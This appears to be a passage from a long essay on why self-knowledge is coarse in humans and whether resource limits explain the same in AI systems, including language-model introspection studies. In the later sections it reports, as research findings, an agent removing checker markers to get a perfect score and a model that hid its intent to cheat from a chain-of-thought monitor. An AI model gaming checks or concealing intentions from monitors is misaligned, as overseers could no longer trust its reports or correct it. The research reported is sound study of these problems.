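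In a reply published alongside the 2011 article, Hugo Mercier suggested that the errors it describes could be by-products of a general wish to think well of oneself, a tendency to look for reasons to support what one already believes, and a lack of access to the unconscious mind. Poor self-knowledge would then be one of the causes of self-deception. In another reply, Steven Heine objected that people in East Asia overrate themselves much less than Westerners do. He thought that overrating oneself helps where people value confidence more than harmonious relationships and does harm where they don't. The experiments with an audience count partly against Mercier's explanation, because none of his three mechanisms obviously depends on having someone to persuade. They don't rebut Heine's objection, so culture may explain a good deal of the flattering errors.

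Self-deception cannot be the main reason for poor self-knowledge, because most of what people don't know about themselves, such as the details of their neurons or the hour at which they formed a belief, is not embarrassing. Self-deception may also require storing more information than honesty does. Von Hippel and Trivers propose that the truth can survive in unconscious memories and attitudes while a more convenient version is available to consciousness. Such a self-deceiver has to store both versions, whereas if limited resources were the explanation, we would expect at most one.

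### Protection from oneself

Minsky offered a different reason in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, in a section titled "Self-Knowledge Is Dangerous". He accepted that a mind that wanted to improve itself could benefit from knowing how it works, but thought it might easily wreck itself. He asked whether this is why so much of the mind stays hidden.

Minsky's main example is pleasure. The pleasure of success teaches an agent to repeat whatever led to the success. If the agent could produce the feeling at will, it would have no reason to accomplish anything, and Minsky wrote that this "would be the end of everything". He thought that every machine that learns needs protection against getting stuck in a rewarding loop, and that boredom gives people some of that protection. Animal experiments support his concern. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever repeatedly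 to receive electrical stimulation in certain parts of the brain. In a later experiment, some rats that could eat for only an hour a day chose the stimulation over food and starved.

He also worried about the ideals that people form in early childhood, which shape the sort of person they want to be. Someone who changes their mind in the ordinary way can reverse the change if it turns out badly, because they still have the standards by which to judge the result. But changing the ideals changes those standards, so nothing would prompt the person to go back.

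These dangers come from control, and it is not clear that ignorance is a good defence against them. *Controlling Pleasure* (Davies, 2008), a blog post on Minsky's idea, concludes that evolution works against the ability to feel pleasure at will, so the system that grants pleasure must be outside the control of the parts that make decisions. That system could still be open to inspection, just as a driver can read the fuel gauge of a car with a sealed tank. The rats knew nothing about their brains, yet they came to harm as soon as they had a lever. People who discover a drug are in much the same position.

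If poor self-knowledge protected people from meddling with their own minds, the gaps should cluster around motivation, where meddling would do the most damage. But hunger, thirst, boredom and pain are among the states that people notice most easily. *From Pain to Suffering*, a draft chapter of a later book by Minsky, describes how pain fixes attention on the injured part and regains control of the mind whatever distraction a person tries. The person is acutely aware of the pain but has very little power to turn it off.

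People are often ignorant of their deeper motives. This fits Minsky's suggestion better, but self-deception or a need to save effort would also explain this ignorance. Minsky presents both explanations in *The Self*, where he discusses why people like to think of themselves as having a single self that makes all their decisions. A character called the Psychotherapist suggests that this idea makes life pleasant by hiding how much unwelcome goals control us. Another, the Pragmatist, suggests that it makes people efficient by stopping them from trying to understand everything all the time.

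Protection and efficiency are just as hard to separate in what Minsky called censors. These are hypothetical processes that stop a dangerous idea before it occurs, so that someone sitting by a fire never thinks of putting a finger in the flame. According to *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, a censor can work so well that people don't know it is there, and can speed up their thinking by not interrupting other thoughts. A mind could have censors for either reason or both.

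Minsky also thought insulation mattered for a reason other than danger. Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* reports his view that it might be even more important to know how parts of the brain are insulated from one another than how they are connected, because too many connections would cause a traffic jam. This is a version of the resource argument, in which the scarce resource is the capacity to carry signals.

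### A self-model made for talking

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett connects the user illusion with communication. An animal that never talks can act on its perceptions and wants without keeping a summary of them, but people who talk have to choose what to tell others, so they need some version of their own thoughts to choose from. On this view, human self-knowledge is simplified because people use it to explain themselves to others, who can understand the explanation only in familiar terms.

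Words for the mind do seem to suit this purpose. In Minsky (2005), *Consciousness*, a character called the Psychologist suggests that vague terms such as "awareness" help people to communicate because everyone has the same kinds of jumbled ideas. Minsky describes a woman, Joan, who hears a car while crossing a road, hesitates, sprints to the other side and later wonders what her friends would have thought if her bad knee had failed. He lists 27 things she did, including recognising the sound, imagining two outcomes, choosing between them and evaluating her choice. Anyone who asks how conscious Joan was lumps all of these together.

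Minsky also proposes how a single word might come to stand for so many activities. Suppose some part of the brain detects when a person is using recent memories, thinking one step at a time, using words or symbols, and consulting a model of themselves, all at once. If the detector proves useful, people may attach a word such as "conscious" to its signal and then assume the word refers to a single thing. The signal would be very coarse, but a listener could understand it immediately.

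The communication account implies that the detail in a self-model depends on what listeners can use. Speech conveys information slowly, at an average of about 39 bits a second according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. People would therefore describe themselves coarsely even if self-monitoring took no energy. Verbal reports may understate self-knowledge, since a person may be able to tell two feelings apart but have only one word for both. To test the account properly, researchers would need to check whether people's self-knowledge is equally coarse when they show it without words, for example by matching one feeling to another.

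Communication cannot explain all of the self-model. Infants and animals act on hunger, thirst and tiredness without discussing them, and balance requires much information about the body that nobody puts into words. The communication account is much more convincing for the categories people use to describe their thoughts, which the resource argument does little to explain. In the experiments with transformers, agents with an attention schema were easier for other agents to predict, so a self-model may have social uses even without language.

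### Improvements that never arose

A useful ability can be missing even if it would not have needed too many resources. No mammal has six limbs, for example, because all mammals develop according to a body plan with four, and a mutation that added a useful extra pair would have to change many things at once. Better introspection may be missing for the same kind of reason, since the brains of human ancestors evolved to control bodies and interpret the outside world.

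On this account, people should sometimes lack information that would be useful and easy to collect, and a study of sleep provides a possible example. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported in 2003 on 48 adults, some of whom slept no more than four or six hours a night for two weeks. Their performance on tests of attention and memory kept getting worse, until they did as badly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. But their ratings of their own sleepiness rose only a little after the first few days, and they were largely unaware of how much worse they had become. A more accurate sense of impairment could have prevented many accidents, and a single reading would have been enough.

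This finding counts somewhat against the resource argument but does not refute it. The brain may have no simple way of measuring its own impairment. Sleepiness that kept increasing might also have been a nuisance to ancestors who could not get more sleep, so selection could have favoured a feeling that levels off.

The explanation that the right variant never arose is too easy, since it could be given for any missing ability. It is more plausible for entirely new kinds of self-knowledge than for improvements to existing ones. In the 2010 study by Fleming and his colleagues, people whose confidence was a better guide to whether they were right tended to have more grey matter in the front part of the prefrontal cortex. Evolution could act on these differences if they are partly inherited, which the study did not test. The variation needed for better confidence judgements may therefore have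 been available all along, but nobody has found a person who can feel when they formed a belief.

### Introspection as an untrained skill

Paul Churchland argued in 1985 that people could learn to introspect in the terms of neuroscience, as the imaginary neuralist does. He compared this to the way training changes perception. Conductors can hear one instrument in an orchestra that sounds like a single mass to other people, and wine tasters can pick out ingredients that most drinkers would miss, though they have the same ears and tongues as everyone else. On this account, human introspection is coarse because people haven't been trained to do it better.

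People who learn about wine can find out whether they were right, but they rarely get such feedback about their own minds. If lack of training explains poor self-knowledge, practice with good feedback should improve introspection a great deal. The resource argument implies that some improvements would take more effort than they are worth, and that people would lose any they had no use for.

Researchers have tested this with confidence judgements. In 2019 Jason Carpenter, Stephen Fleming and colleagues rewarded people over several sessions for giving confidence ratings that matched their accuracy. The ratings became more informative, and the improvement carried over from a visual task to a memory task. But Martin Rouy and colleagues noticed that participants had received no reward in the first session, and that the instructions did not match the reward scheme. When they repeated the training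 in 2022 without these flaws, they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

Training people to notice their heartbeat raises a similar problem. People who receive feedback about their heart rate become better at counting their heartbeats without touching their pulse, but Christopher Ring and colleagues concluded in 2015 that feedback mainly changes what people believe about how fast their heart beats. Someone who learns that their heart usually beats about 70 times a minute can estimate the count well without feeling any beats, so they have gained accurate self-knowledge without introspection.

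Neurofeedback shows people a live measure of their own brain activity, which can help them learn to control it. In a 2011 study, Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues asked people lying in a brain scanner to make a disc on a screen grow by whatever mental effort they liked. The disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for stripes at a particular angle, but the participants did not know this. Over several days they learned to make the disc grow, and afterwards they were better at recognising stripes at that angle, but they did not know what they had been practising. As in Minsky's example of biofeedback, they gained control without understanding the mechanism.

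None of these studies gives people new categories for their own states, which is what Churchland had in mind. Some forms of meditation may come closer. Kammerer and Frankish mention them as a possible case of introspection that learning and attention can reshape, though they consider it debatable whether meditation is flexible enough to count. Churchland could still be right, since conductors and wine tasters train for years while experiments on introspection usually last days or weeks, but there is little evidence for his view.

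### Are these only stories about evolution?

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists were too ready to invent a purpose for every trait and, when one story failed, to replace it with another. The accounts in this section and the resource argument are open to the same criticism, because fossils preserve little evidence of how brains worked, and nobody can rerun human evolution with self-monitoring that takes more or fewer resources.

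The complaint is fair about the past, but these accounts also have consequences for living people. A person might be able to accept or reject them on the basis of results like these:

| Explanation | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Limited resources | People lack useful information that would be easy to collect |
| Mind-reading | People who find mind-reading hard know their own minds as well as anyone |
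| Self-deception | Errors are no more flattering when there is someone to persuade |
| Protection | People are well informed about their motives but cannot change them at will |
| Communication | People know as much about states they never discuss as about those they do |
| Missing variation | People inherit differences in the ability that is supposed never to have arisen |
| Lack of training | Long practice with good feedback makes no difference |

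Researchers have looked for several of these results. Their findings support the self-deception explanation and mostly support the mind-reading one, while what people know about hunger and pain counts against the protection explanation. The results for training are discouraging, and the sleep study counts slightly against the resource argument. This evidence is not conclusive, but it gives some basis for judging the explanations.

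An explanation can still become untestable if its supporters keep adjusting it. Some theorists hold that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place, so self-knowledge comes first. They predicted that autistic people would have normal self-knowledge, and the confidence results of Nicholson and colleagues count against this. But as Nicholson and colleagues point out, the same results would fit a version of the theory in which autistic people's difficulty starts with self-knowledge and spreads to their understanding of others.

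Comparisons between species can test some claims about how self-monitoring evolved. If an animal that cannot read minds turned out to monitor its own uncertainty, self-monitoring probably did not begin as mind-reading applied to oneself. This is why the dispute about betting monkeys matters. In *Studying introspection in animals and AIs*, Browning and Veit (2023) regret that researchers have paid so little attention to introspection outside humans, and offer guidance on how to study it.

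### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these explanations fit together well. People might learn about their beliefs by mind-reading, describe them in terms that suit conversation, and lack a separate faculty for self-knowledge because it would use too many resources. Self-deception fits too, if it explains only flattering errors about traits people care about.

Other pairs of explanations conflict, at least when applied to the same gap in self-knowledge. If a better form of introspection was selected against because of the resources it needed, that form must have arisen, which the missing-variation account denies. People might still learn an ability that never arose in any inherited form, but training will not help if the brain lacks the necessary wiring. And if poor self-knowledge protects people from themselves, those who successfully train their introspection should come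 to harm more often than others, which nobody has shown.

Different gaps may also have different causes. Limited resources explain our ignorance of individual neurons better than self-deception does, because hiding neurons from ourselves would serve no purpose, and better than protection does, because a person could observe a neuron without being able to change it. Missing variation remains a serious rival, but the resource argument has an advantage here because, even if a mutation had produced a cable that reported on every neuron, the cable would have used enough energy for selection to remove it. There is no comparable energy estimate for the bystanders who didn't notice that other people's presence had affected them, and self-deception, mind-reading and missing variation all explain their ignorance at least as well as limited resources do.

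## Whether the same pressures act on artificial systems

Unlike researchers who study human evolution, engineers can change how many resources a machine uses to monitor itself and how much it gains by doing so. Some of the machines they build keep exact records of their own states, while others have no information about themselves. Each premise of the argument therefore needs checking again for machines, and whether it holds depends on the kind of machine.

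### Evolution, training and engineering

| | Natural selection | Training | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it favours | More surviving offspring | A better score on the training task | Whatever the builder wants and can pay for |
| What a self-model takes up | Energy and tissue | Part of a network of fixed size | Money, memory, delay and engineers' time |
| What happens to useless detail | Selection removes it if the waste is large enough | It may stay, since it does not lower the score | It stays until somebody removes it |

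Engineers usually fix the size of a neural network before training it, and an ordinary network does the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given size. A brain that tracked itself in more detail would have to fire more spikes, but a network of fixed size uses about the same energy with or without a self-model. The self-model only takes up capacity that the task could have used. If the network has capacity to spare, training does very little to remove the self-model.

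Some common techniques penalize or remove unneeded parts. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if the task needs it. Pruning deletes the weights that matter least. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, mentions an early version from 1989, Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates how much the error would rise if a weight were removed. Pruning applies the third premise directly, but it selects weights by their effect on the task score, so it would also delete a self-model that was useful only to the engineers.

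Engineers can also give a machine a purpose that no animal has. Browning and Veit suggest asking which kinds of introspection would be worth having, given what the machine is for. They discuss robots that care for people. Talking to others is one of many things that help humans survive, but it may be a care robot's whole purpose, so the robot might need to think about minds in human terms.

When people design a self-model directly, they decide what it leaves out. Graziano (2016), in *Consciousness Engineered*, imagines building a robot that answers questions about an apple from simplified models of the apple, of itself and of its own attention. The robot cannot explain how its attention works because its models leave that out, but the builder could add a paragraph about it that would take up less than a kilobyte.

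### Reading the numbers

A personal computer can report its memory use and the dates of its files using almost no resources, as Kammerer and Frankish observe. It needs such records anyway, because an operating system could not allocate memory without knowing which parts were free. Programmers also decided in advance what each record means.

A neural network's weights are also stored in a file that anyone with permission can copy. Llama 3 70B, Meta's 2024 language model, has about 70 billion weights, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes. Its activations are also easy to record. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model passes 8,192 numbers from layer to layer through 80 layers. Saving them all takes roughly 1.3 megabytes per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens, only a few kilobytes of text, produces 1.3 gigabytes of records. As with Google's tracing system, storing the records is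 a larger burden than making them. Engineers can also pause a network partway through, inspect it for as long as they like and resume it from the same point, so the records need not be out of date.

A computer can read the file that stores a neural network's weights, but the network running on it uses the weights without receiving them as input. An agent built around a language model could open the file if its developers allowed it to. But even at one token per weight, a model that takes in a million tokens at a time would need at least 70,000 rounds to read 70 billion weights.

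Activations are more accessible, because each layer of the network receives what earlier layers have computed. A language model therefore doesn't need extra wiring to carry this information, as the cortex would. But access to activations does not prove that a model uses them to know its own states, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may predict its own behaviour well without any awareness of its own processing.

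### Understanding the numbers

Some figures exist for how much work it would take to interpret the signals in neural networks, and they are large, but nobody has a figure for a brain.

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train additional networks to convert the activations into a longer list of features. They hope each feature stands for one recognisable idea, such as a city or an error in computer code. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of these networks for its Gemma 3 language models. The company reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights to make them, while the five Gemma 3 models have about 44 billion weights in total. No single analysis needs the whole collection, because it covers many layers and includes several versions of the networks.

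Identifying the features does not show how they work together. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer. The method gave a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Understanding each one took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Interactions between parts make the work harder. Suppose two parts of a network do the same job. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both would ruin the result. To discover this, an investigator has to test pairs. A network of 24 parts has 276 pairs, and a network with a million features has about 500 billion. Tomaszewski cites a 2026 paper by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that testing parts one at a time can miss those whose importance depends on others.

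Interpretation is much more worthwhile for machines than it would be for people, because every copy of a model has the same weights. An interpretation of one copy also applies to millions of others, at least until the developer releases a new version. Two people's neurons have different connections, so a detailed map of one brain would not fit the other. The first premise still holds for large neural networks, but mainly at the stage of interpretation, which Minsky thought was the main obstacle.

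### A self-monitor on a tight budget

Some engineers have to limit how much their systems monitor themselves, just as the argument describes. Microcontrollers, for example, are tiny computers that may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory and run on a battery. Some run small neural networks that recognise sounds or images, and these networks often remain confident after the lighting changes or a sensor drifts, even though they make more mistakes.

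*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor for such devices. Small attachments at two or three layers each predict that layer's activations from a compressed summary of the previous layer's. A large mismatch between the predicted and actual activations suggests that the input is unlike the training data. The monitor combines the mismatches into one score, which the device can use to determine whether to accept the network's answer.

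The monitor takes up a few tens of kilobytes and adds no more than about 2% to the arithmetic. It scores about 0.9 for distinguishing the network's failures from its successes, on the scale where Anna and Ben scored 0.75. Several rival methods often needed more memory than the smaller devices had. The engineers faced limited resources and chose a coarse self-model that works well. All the methods they compared produce a single measure of uncertainty, so the comparison does not show how useful a more detailed report would be.

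### A robot that manages its battery and motors

Mobile robots are the machines most like animals, since they can run out of energy and damage themselves. As in the body, detailed information stays close to where it is used. The electronics in a robot's battery pack monitor the voltage of individual cells, because one overcharged cell can start a fire, while the route-planning software needs only an estimate of how far the robot can still travel. Similarly, a motor controller may adjust the current thousands of times a second, but the planner needs only a signal that the arm has reached its target.

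Some robots reduce their self-assessment to a single signal. *From self-assessment to frustration, a small step toward autonomy in robotic navigation* describes one that learns to predict what it will sense next during normal navigation. An artificial neuron called "distress" tracks whether the prediction errors are growing, shrinking or failing to improve, and suppresses the current strategy accordingly. When distress reaches a threshold, a neuron called "frustration" fires and the robot can call for help.

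In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape from the way its body tilted when it moved. It kept several candidate models of itself and chose movements for which the models predicted different results. When it lost part of a leg, it revised its model and found a new way to walk. Robots of this kind fit the resource argument well, because the model described the limbs and joints, which mattered for walking, and left out the electronics, which did not.

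### A chat assistant

A chat assistant begins as a language model that learns to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and little of it describes the model, so accurate self-knowledge hardly improves the model's predictions at this stage. A comment on the online post *skepticism about introspection in llms* contrasts this with human evolution. People depend on teaching one another skills, and the hard part of a skill often happens in the teacher's head, so natural selection may have favoured people who could put their own procedures into words. Language models instead learn by predicting the text of other systems. If so, some detailed self-knowledge was worth having for humans.

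An assistant can nevertheless describe itself at length, because it can draw on human writing about minds and AI, and because developers train it to give its name and list its abilities. Such a description can be detailed and still wrong. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often identified itself as OpenAI's ChatGPT, probably because its training text included some of ChatGPT's answers. Limited resources do not explain this kind of mistake, because storing the right name would take no more capacity.

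An assistant has a clear use for one piece of self-knowledge, namely how likely its answer is to be right. Whether training rewards it depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses p points. If the assistant has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is

c − p(1 − c)

so it should answer only if c is greater than p/(1 + p). If p is zero, it should always answer, and knowing c is worthless.

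Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the others. If wrong answers lose nothing, it does best to answer everything, and it scores 0.6 on average whether or not it can tell the two kinds of question apart. If wrong answers lose one point, answering everything scores 0.2, while answering only the easier half scores 0.4. Telling the two kinds apart therefore adds 0.2 points per question, but only when wrong answers are penalized. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that most of the prominent tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, which encourages language models to guess. Training under such scoring could leave an assistant with no usable sense of its own uncertainty, even if acquiring one would have been easy.

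Agents that deal with other agents have another reason to model themselves. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that intelligent agents in general may develop knowledge of their own thinking, because in games and negotiations they have to model others who are modelling them. This fits the finding that transformers predicted each other better when they had an attention schema. But the self-model would mainly need to cover behaviour. A negotiating agent benefits from knowing that it tends to accept the second offer, but gains nothing more from knowing which activations cause this.

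### An agent that changes itself

Detailed self-knowledge should be most useful to an agent that edits its own code or helps train its successor, but at least one such agent has improved itself without needing to understand the network inside it. In May 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites the program surrounding a language model. It examines records of tasks it failed, proposes a change to its own readable code, and tests the new version. Over many rounds its success rate on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%, while the language model's weights stayed fixed.

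Tomaszewski tested whether a system can learn more about its own workings by experimenting on itself. He built a small system from 24 components and gave each a known role, such as being essential or backing up another, but did not give this information to the learning part. The learning part removed or replaced components, observed what happened, and trained a self-model to predict the effects of combinations it had not tried.

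Over 30 repetitions, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 with four pairs tested to 0.0148 with 56, about a fifth of all possible pairs. When Tomaszewski used the self-model's predictions to choose changes to the system, the changes fell short of the best available one by an average of 0.26 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.38 when the predictions were ignored. But using the predictions was not significantly better than a simpler method that relied on a memory of the measured effects. The system was also poor at recognising components that were useful only in combination, and a rule for choosing informative experiments was no better than choosing at random.

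These results suggest that a self-modifying agent can make considerable progress by recording the effects of its changes, without a general model of itself. Tomaszewski's system was tiny, though, and he notes that experiments on the largest models may be expensive and some changes may be unsafe or irreversible. The case for self-understanding is stronger when an agent trains a successor, because a small improvement would benefit every copy. But the knowledge it needs is largely general knowledge about how networks learn, which a human engineer could use just as well.

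### Truthful reports for operators

A system's operators may need truthful reports about how it works so that they can fix faults, check for bias or find out what caused an accident, but providing these reports may not raise the system's score on its task. The formula that weighs self-information against reward still applies, but the reward has to include the operators' benefit, and training will account for that benefit only if the developer adds it to the score.

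*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) proposes an architecture in which one level chooses actions and a higher level takes the lower level's conclusions as input, so that the system can report on them. The designers label every factor in the model, so an auditor can read from its structure what contributed to a decision. This is only a proposal, and it depends on people choosing the factors in advance. The features in a large language model come without labels, so somebody would first have to interpret them.

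Developers can reward truthful reports only if they can check them. It is easy to check whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run, but much harder to check why it preferred one plan to another. A developer who rewards reports for sounding candid may get reports that sound candid without being accurate. A system that loses points on its task for admitting a shortcut will also tend to learn not to admit it. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a method that rewards honesty separately from the task. After answering, the model writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions, and the reward for an honest confession has no effect on the reward for the answer.

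Auditors rarely need to know about individual weights, so even these reports can be coarse. But the reports must be accurate about the sources the system used, the rules it broke and the reasons for its decisions. Ordinary training encourages less accuracy than this, partly because resources are limited and partly because the agent does not benefit from it.

### Detail kept outside the agent

Much of the detail can stay outside the agent. An aircraft's flight recorder, for instance, holds 25 hours of readings that the pilots never consult in flight. Similarly, an AI agent does not have to remember every change it has made to a program if a version history lists them, and it can search its logs when something goes wrong. Interpretability tools like those for the Gemma models could also let the agent look up its activations when needed.

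The agent still needs to know when to look something up and which tool to use. In the eight-core example, an agent that always received the flag and fetched the full log one time in ten would handle about 1.7 bits per occasion, compared with 8 if it always received the log. This reduces only the information that reaches the agent, because somebody still has to build and store the log.

Such an agent resembles the scientist who studies their own brain scans, except that a fast enough tool could routinely return results in time to guide what the agent was doing. On Kammerer and Frankish's definition, the agent could then introspect by consulting the tool, if the results concerned its current mental states. It would not have privileged access, since anyone with the same tool could learn the same things.

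An agent that can change its own records could also falsify them. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on. Operators who want an audit therefore have good reason to keep the records where the agent cannot alter them. Outsiders may also attack the system, and Browning and Veit repeat Kammerer and Frankish's suggestion that AI systems might benefit from many separate, distributed forms of introspection to deal with such attacks. An attacker who corrupted one monitor would then not control them all.

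An agent that uses external tools can have a coarse self-model, as the argument predicts, while the agent and its tools together have a detailed one. Whether the system's self-model is coarse depends on whether the tools count as part of the system.

### Networks that learn to predict themselves

The resource argument usually takes a system as given and asks how detailed a model of it would be worth having. A network in training can also change the thing that it models. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify pictures or text and, at the same time, to predict some of their own activations. Training reduced the sum

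a × task error + b × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

where a and b set the importance of each part. Both the prediction and the actual activation depend on the network's weights. Training can therefore reduce the second part by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for half of the inputs and 10 for the rest, and the network always guesses 5. The squared error is 25. If the activation varied only between 4 and 6, the same guess would have an error of 1.

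The networks had to recognise handwritten digits, sort small photographs into ten categories, or tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. For the digits, Premakumar and colleagues tested hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons and five levels of emphasis on self-prediction, training each version ten times. They measured complexity by the spread of the weights in the final layer and by an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively used. Before measuring, they removed the outputs that made the self-predictions, so that they compared networks of the same structure.

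In all three tasks, networks trained to predict themselves were simpler on both measures, and the effective number of parameters fell further as the emphasis on self-prediction increased. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, though it rose a little for the film reviews. But digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden neurons did badly at recognising digits when the emphasis on self-prediction was greatest.

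If this result holds more widely, self-modelling can reduce the resources it needs by making the system simpler, because a detailed model of a simple system may take fewer resources than a coarse model of a complicated one. An efficient designer could then simplify the system instead of coarsening the model. Learning to self-model still used a good deal of capacity. Predicting all 512 activations would add about 263,000 weights to a digit network that otherwise has about 407,000, although an engineer can delete the added weights after training and keep the simpler network.

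It is less clear that self-knowledge caused the simplification. One commenter on the team's post, *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, pointed out that a network could become simpler without learning anything about itself, by always guessing zero and shrinking its activations towards zero. The team replied that their method depends on how the activations vary together, and agreed to compare it with a direct penalty on large activations. Another commenter suspected that self-prediction merely used up spare capacity in networks that were too large for their tasks. These alternatives are hard to rule out because Premakumar and colleagues do not report how accurately the networks predicted themselves.

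Later work has given the idea some indirect support. In the transformer experiments of *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, only 5% of the networks' training objective was to predict their own attention. Even so, other networks could judge these networks' attention more easily, as one would expect if self-modelling had made it more regular. Tomaszewski's system also learned to predict itself, but he did not test whether it became simpler. All of these networks were small, and the researchers who ran the 2024 experiments said it was not yet clear whether their method would work in larger ones.

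### Which human explanations carry over

Several of the rival explanations of human self-ignorance have counterparts in machines. A language model learns to describe minds from text about people and may then apply those descriptions to itself, much as Carruthers thinks people turn mind-reading on themselves. The communication account carries over easily, because a chat assistant has to describe itself in terms its users understand. The counterpart of missing variation is a limit set by the network's design. If no part of a network receives the weights as input, ordinary training cannot teach it to sense them, however useful that might be.

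Minsky's worry about minds that can give themselves pleasure at will applies to an agent that could raise its own score directly. Developers can prevent this by letting the agent read the scoring rules but not change them.

Von Hippel and Trivers thought that people deceive themselves partly because liars give themselves away. A machine would face similar pressure if developers looked inside it for signs of dishonesty and penalised what they found. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported something like this in a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting. When they penalised it for writing that it intended to cheat, it often kept cheating without saying so. The model had learned to hide its intention from the monitor, which is weaker than self-deception because it does not require the model to believe its own falsehood.

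Lack of training in self-report probably explains more of machines' coarse self-knowledge than any of these pressures. Developers have mostly trained networks to perform tasks, and only recently to report on themselves. They can save a network's activations and, as far as anyone can interpret them, compare them with its reports to give it feedback that people rarely get about their own minds.

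## What language models can report about their own workings

Language models can answer questions about themselves, and researchers can often check the answers against the models' behaviour or activations. If the argument from limited resources holds for these models, they should be able to report coarse facts relevant to their behaviour but know little about the computations behind their answers. The same pattern could also arise because developers have given the models little practice at describing themselves, or because their training text is full of people describing themselves.

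### What should count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They conclude that Gemini was imitating the accounts people give of their own writing.

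Comșa and Shanahan count a language model's correct reports about its temperature as a minimal kind of introspection. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Whoever runs the model chooses it, and the model does not receive the number as input. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. It did better when they told it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting it produced a strange line about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". It sometimes got this wrong, but the temperature shapes the sentence and the sentence shapes the judgement. The correct answers therefore meet their "lightweight" definition, on which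 a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a system can accurately report an internal state, and do so because of that state, without introspecting. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

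They repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than other models did, and none did better than chance. The models seem to have relied on general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like.

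If the definition of introspection takes computation into account, then whether a model introspects depends on how much less computation it needs than an outsider would to learn about its states. A language model computes its activations anyway, so using one of them in a report might take almost no extra work, whereas an outsider would have to record the activations and train another program to interpret them. If so, the first premise of the resource argument would be false for those states. Song and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model with a shortcut to the value of a single neuron. They are inclined to exclude it because the state seems too low-level to be introspected. The case still matters for the resource argument, because a model that could easily report its own neurons would be a counterexample to the first premise.

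### Predicting and describing their own choices

A model's reports about how it tends to behave are the easiest to check. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a feature of their answer to a question, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. They then asked the question separately and compared the answer with the prediction. The models did badly until they fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a particular kind of example. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4o improved its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of questions it had not practised.

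They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning, its predictions about itself changed too.

A model could do all this without any standing knowledge of itself, by working out its answer internally and then reading off the feature in question, much as someone can find out which city they would name first by silently naming one. Binder and colleagues themselves suggest this mechanism and call it self-simulation. Self-simulation seems to fit poorly with the definition of privileged access that Song and colleagues propose, because an outsider could ask the model the question and read the answer with about the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues nevertheless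 cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of such access. In another 2025 paper, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald argued that a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, and that its advantage in predicting itself is only the extreme case.

As the resource argument would lead one to expect, the models struggled to predict features of their own long outputs, such as stories. A model writes a story one token at a time, running through all its layers for each token, and it cannot simulate hundreds of those runs within the single run that produces a prediction. Binder and colleagues also found that training in self-prediction did not carry over to related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

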